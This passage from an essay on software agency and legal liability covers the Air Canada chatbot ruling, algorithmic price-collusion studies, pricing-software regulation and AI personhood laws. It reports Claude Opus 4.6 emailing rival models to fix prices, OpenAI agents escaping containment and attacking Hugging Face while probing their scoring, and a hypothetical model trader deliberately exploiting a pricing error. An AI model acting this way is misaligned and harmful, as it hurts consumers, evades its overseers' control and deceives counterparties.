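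Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for the rest of the site. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, $650.88, plus interest and fees.

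Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on a careless and misleading statement and lost money as a result. Nobody had to know that the statement was false. Rivers could therefore find Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, without considering what the chatbot knew or meant. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the decision as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

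Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been an agent in the full sense, because it would normally have been liable if a human employee had given the same wrong answer on the telephone. Rivers's comparison with a web page made his decision easier to explain, but the result didn't depend on it, so a philosopher who believes that chatbots act can accept the whole award.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

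The trading software and the chatbot each did something that a human had failed to anticipate. Pricing programs raise a harder problem for the law, because several of them may together produce a result that would be illegal if their owners had agreed on it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products. A separate Q-learning program set each firm's price, with the firm's profit as its reward. In every period both programs chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each program's only input was the two prices from the period before. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from after each, so each program had to learn 3,375 values. The programs started by choosing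 at random and experimented less and less. They could not send messages, and they had no instructions to cooperate and no prior information about the market.

The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. A session ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They measured success by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtained:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

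For example, if a firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, a Δ of 0.85 means it earns 142.50. With two firms, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 for all the learning settings they tried. At one typical setting, they also varied the market.

| Market | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms whose programs give future profits little weight | 16% |

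Programs may charge high prices because they are colluding or because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To rule out the second explanation, Calvano and colleagues took over one program after training and made it cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response. For instance, if both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54. Both prices climbed back over the next few periods. The forced cut cost the firm that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its future profits (with later profits counting for less), and price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

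Economists call the rival's response a punishment because it makes undercutting unprofitable, whether or not the program resents anything. The response is more than a general drift back to the old prices. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, as they would if the cut set off a price war. When the programs gave future profits little weight, so that the threat of later losses could not deter them, prices fell close to the competitive level.

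On Butlin's account, these programs are minimal agents because each learned to set prices whose value depends on what the rival does next. They do not need a concept of a rival or an agreement. Each program uses the other firm's price only as one of the two numbers that determine which row of its table to use.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, far too slow for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues left the question of speed open. Language models largely remove this obstacle because they have already learned about markets from text. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market, and within 300 periods its prices were well above the competitive level. Adding a reminder to the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually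 increases sales led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level.

Models that can write to each other may go further and agree on prices. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that in a version of the vending-machine test with several competing models, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its rivals to propose common prices, and that they went along with it.

### Why competition law needs an agreement

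In the United States, the main law against price-fixing prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law covers agreements and "concerted practices". Under either, and for good reason, authorities usually cannot punish firms just because their prices are high and move together. The owner of a petrol station can see the price across the road, and may decide on her own that a price cut would only start a price war. A court could hardly order her to ignore what she has seen. As Calvano and colleagues note, a policy aimed at explicit agreements does not cover tacit collusion of this kind.

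Pricing programs widen the gap. With human managers, an investigator can look for a meeting or an incriminating email. Two firms that separately install learning programs may have neither, and may not know how their programs keep prices high. The Singapore judges' method of examining the programmers' states of mind would not help much either, because an investigator would find that each programmer wanted to maximise a firm's profit, which is legal. If a manager later found out what the program was doing and left it running, the firm would have the relevant knowledge, but still no agreement with its competitor.

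The emails from Claude Opus 4.6 would be an easier case if real firms were involved, because one side proposed a price and the others adopted it, and after *Moffatt* a company could hardly disown its own program's emails. A competition authority probably wouldn't need to decide whether the models meant what they wrote, though that question might matter to Searle.

Most of the recent legal action has instead involved competitors that use the same pricing service. The best-known case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent, though it may still train its models on such data once the data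 is at least a year old.

The month before, New York had banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents in this way. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers all industries. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

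These measures would probably not cover Calvano and colleagues' two firms. Each had its own program, which saw only prices that a competitor could look up in a real online market. A law that prohibited high prices themselves would cover them, but courts would have to decide what the right price was. Pricing software may also have benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports arguments from the software's defenders that landlords' programs can lower rents more quickly in a downturn, and that better forecasts may tempt members of a cartel to undercut one another. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which undercutting was not profitable.

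A regulator could instead test the programs, as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing one to cut its price and watching how the other responds. The regulator would need access to the software, but not a theory of what it intends.

### Who answers for software

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It says that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose. The text refers to "actions carried out by automated systems", so its drafters accepted that software acts, at least in the broad sense, but they assigned the legal consequences to someone else.

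The model law also bars a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew or should have known this. Applied to the trades in Singapore, this rule might have helped Quoine's customers, because a court would have considered what they could have expected. But the court would still have had to decide what B2C2 should have known when none of its staff was watching.

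Proposals to make software itself legally responsible have not got far. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused, but the European Commission never proposed such a law. Several American states have since moved to rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would do the same, and would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies. It would declare them "nonsentient" as well, although a legislature has no special way of finding out whether something is conscious.

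California has dealt with the issue more directly. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still deny that the system caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law rules out the autonomy defence without implying that AI systems never act on their own.

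California's largest case against an AI developer concerns an attack in July 2026, in which experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and seeks civil penalties and a change in OpenAI's business practices (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified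 (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

The defendant is OpenAI, not the agents, but the state's argument may depend on treating the agents as more than a faulty component. Bonta called the attack a "predictable result" of the company's internal culture. To show that it was predictable, his lawyers may well have to explain what such agents tend to do when they are pursuing a high score and meet a barrier. They would then be using Dennett's intentional stance to prove that a company was careless. The traditional English rule on dog bites worked similarly. An owner was liable if he knew that his dog was inclined to bite, so the dog's inclinations were part of the case against him.

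### What liability says about agency

All these decisions and statutes hold people or companies responsible. A critic of software agency might take this as a sign that, when money is at stake, society does not really believe programs act.

But the law has never matched responsibility to agency very closely. In ancient Rome, slaves ran shops and made contracts, and creditors could often sue the master but not the slave. Slaves were agents in every sense philosophers have proposed, so their lack of legal standing reflected their owners' interests. Conversely, under American maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship, although nobody supposes that a ship has intentions. The ship is a convenient defendant because it is valuable and a court can seize it, while its owner may be abroad.

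There are equally practical reasons for not suing software. A chatbot has no money to compensate a passenger, and its owner is best placed to correct it. If a program could own assets and be liable by itself, a company might put its riskiest business in the program's name and keep very little money in the program's account. These would be good reasons to hold the company liable even if everyone agreed that the program had acted intentionally.

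A pricing program could respond to penalties. If an engineer subtracted a large enough fine from its reward whenever both firms charged high prices, it would presumably learn to charge less. Fining the firm should have the same result, because the firm would then retrain or replace the program. Even if penalties make sense only for beings that can respond to them, and responding requires agency, the program's response doesn't show that it is responsible in the sense that interests Baker or Keshet. For them, blame is appropriate only if the wrongdoer could intend or commit itself to what it did.

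Legal practice is better evidence about whether a program is an agent when a rule requires a particular state of mind, as the law of mistake does. The judges in *Quoine* therefore had to decide where to look for knowledge. Describing the trading software as a tool helped determine who should pay, and it also fitted what the software could do. But this is evidence about only one fairly simple program with a fallback price.

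Suppose B2C2 had used a language model to trade, and the model had written in its working notes that a price 250 times the market rate must be an error and that it should sell quickly before anyone noticed. Its programmer would have known nothing of this, so on the majority's approach B2C2 might still be innocent. Most people would probably find that absurd, since the notes describe just what a dishonest human trader would have thought. A court could avoid this result by treating the program's information as the company's knowledge, much as it already does with what employees know in the course of their work. It would then have accepted that a program can know something for legal purposes, without making the program liable. Searle could still say that the notes meant nothing to the model, but the judges would have had to decide the case by the model's own state, as they did by Boonen's state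 of mind in 2020.
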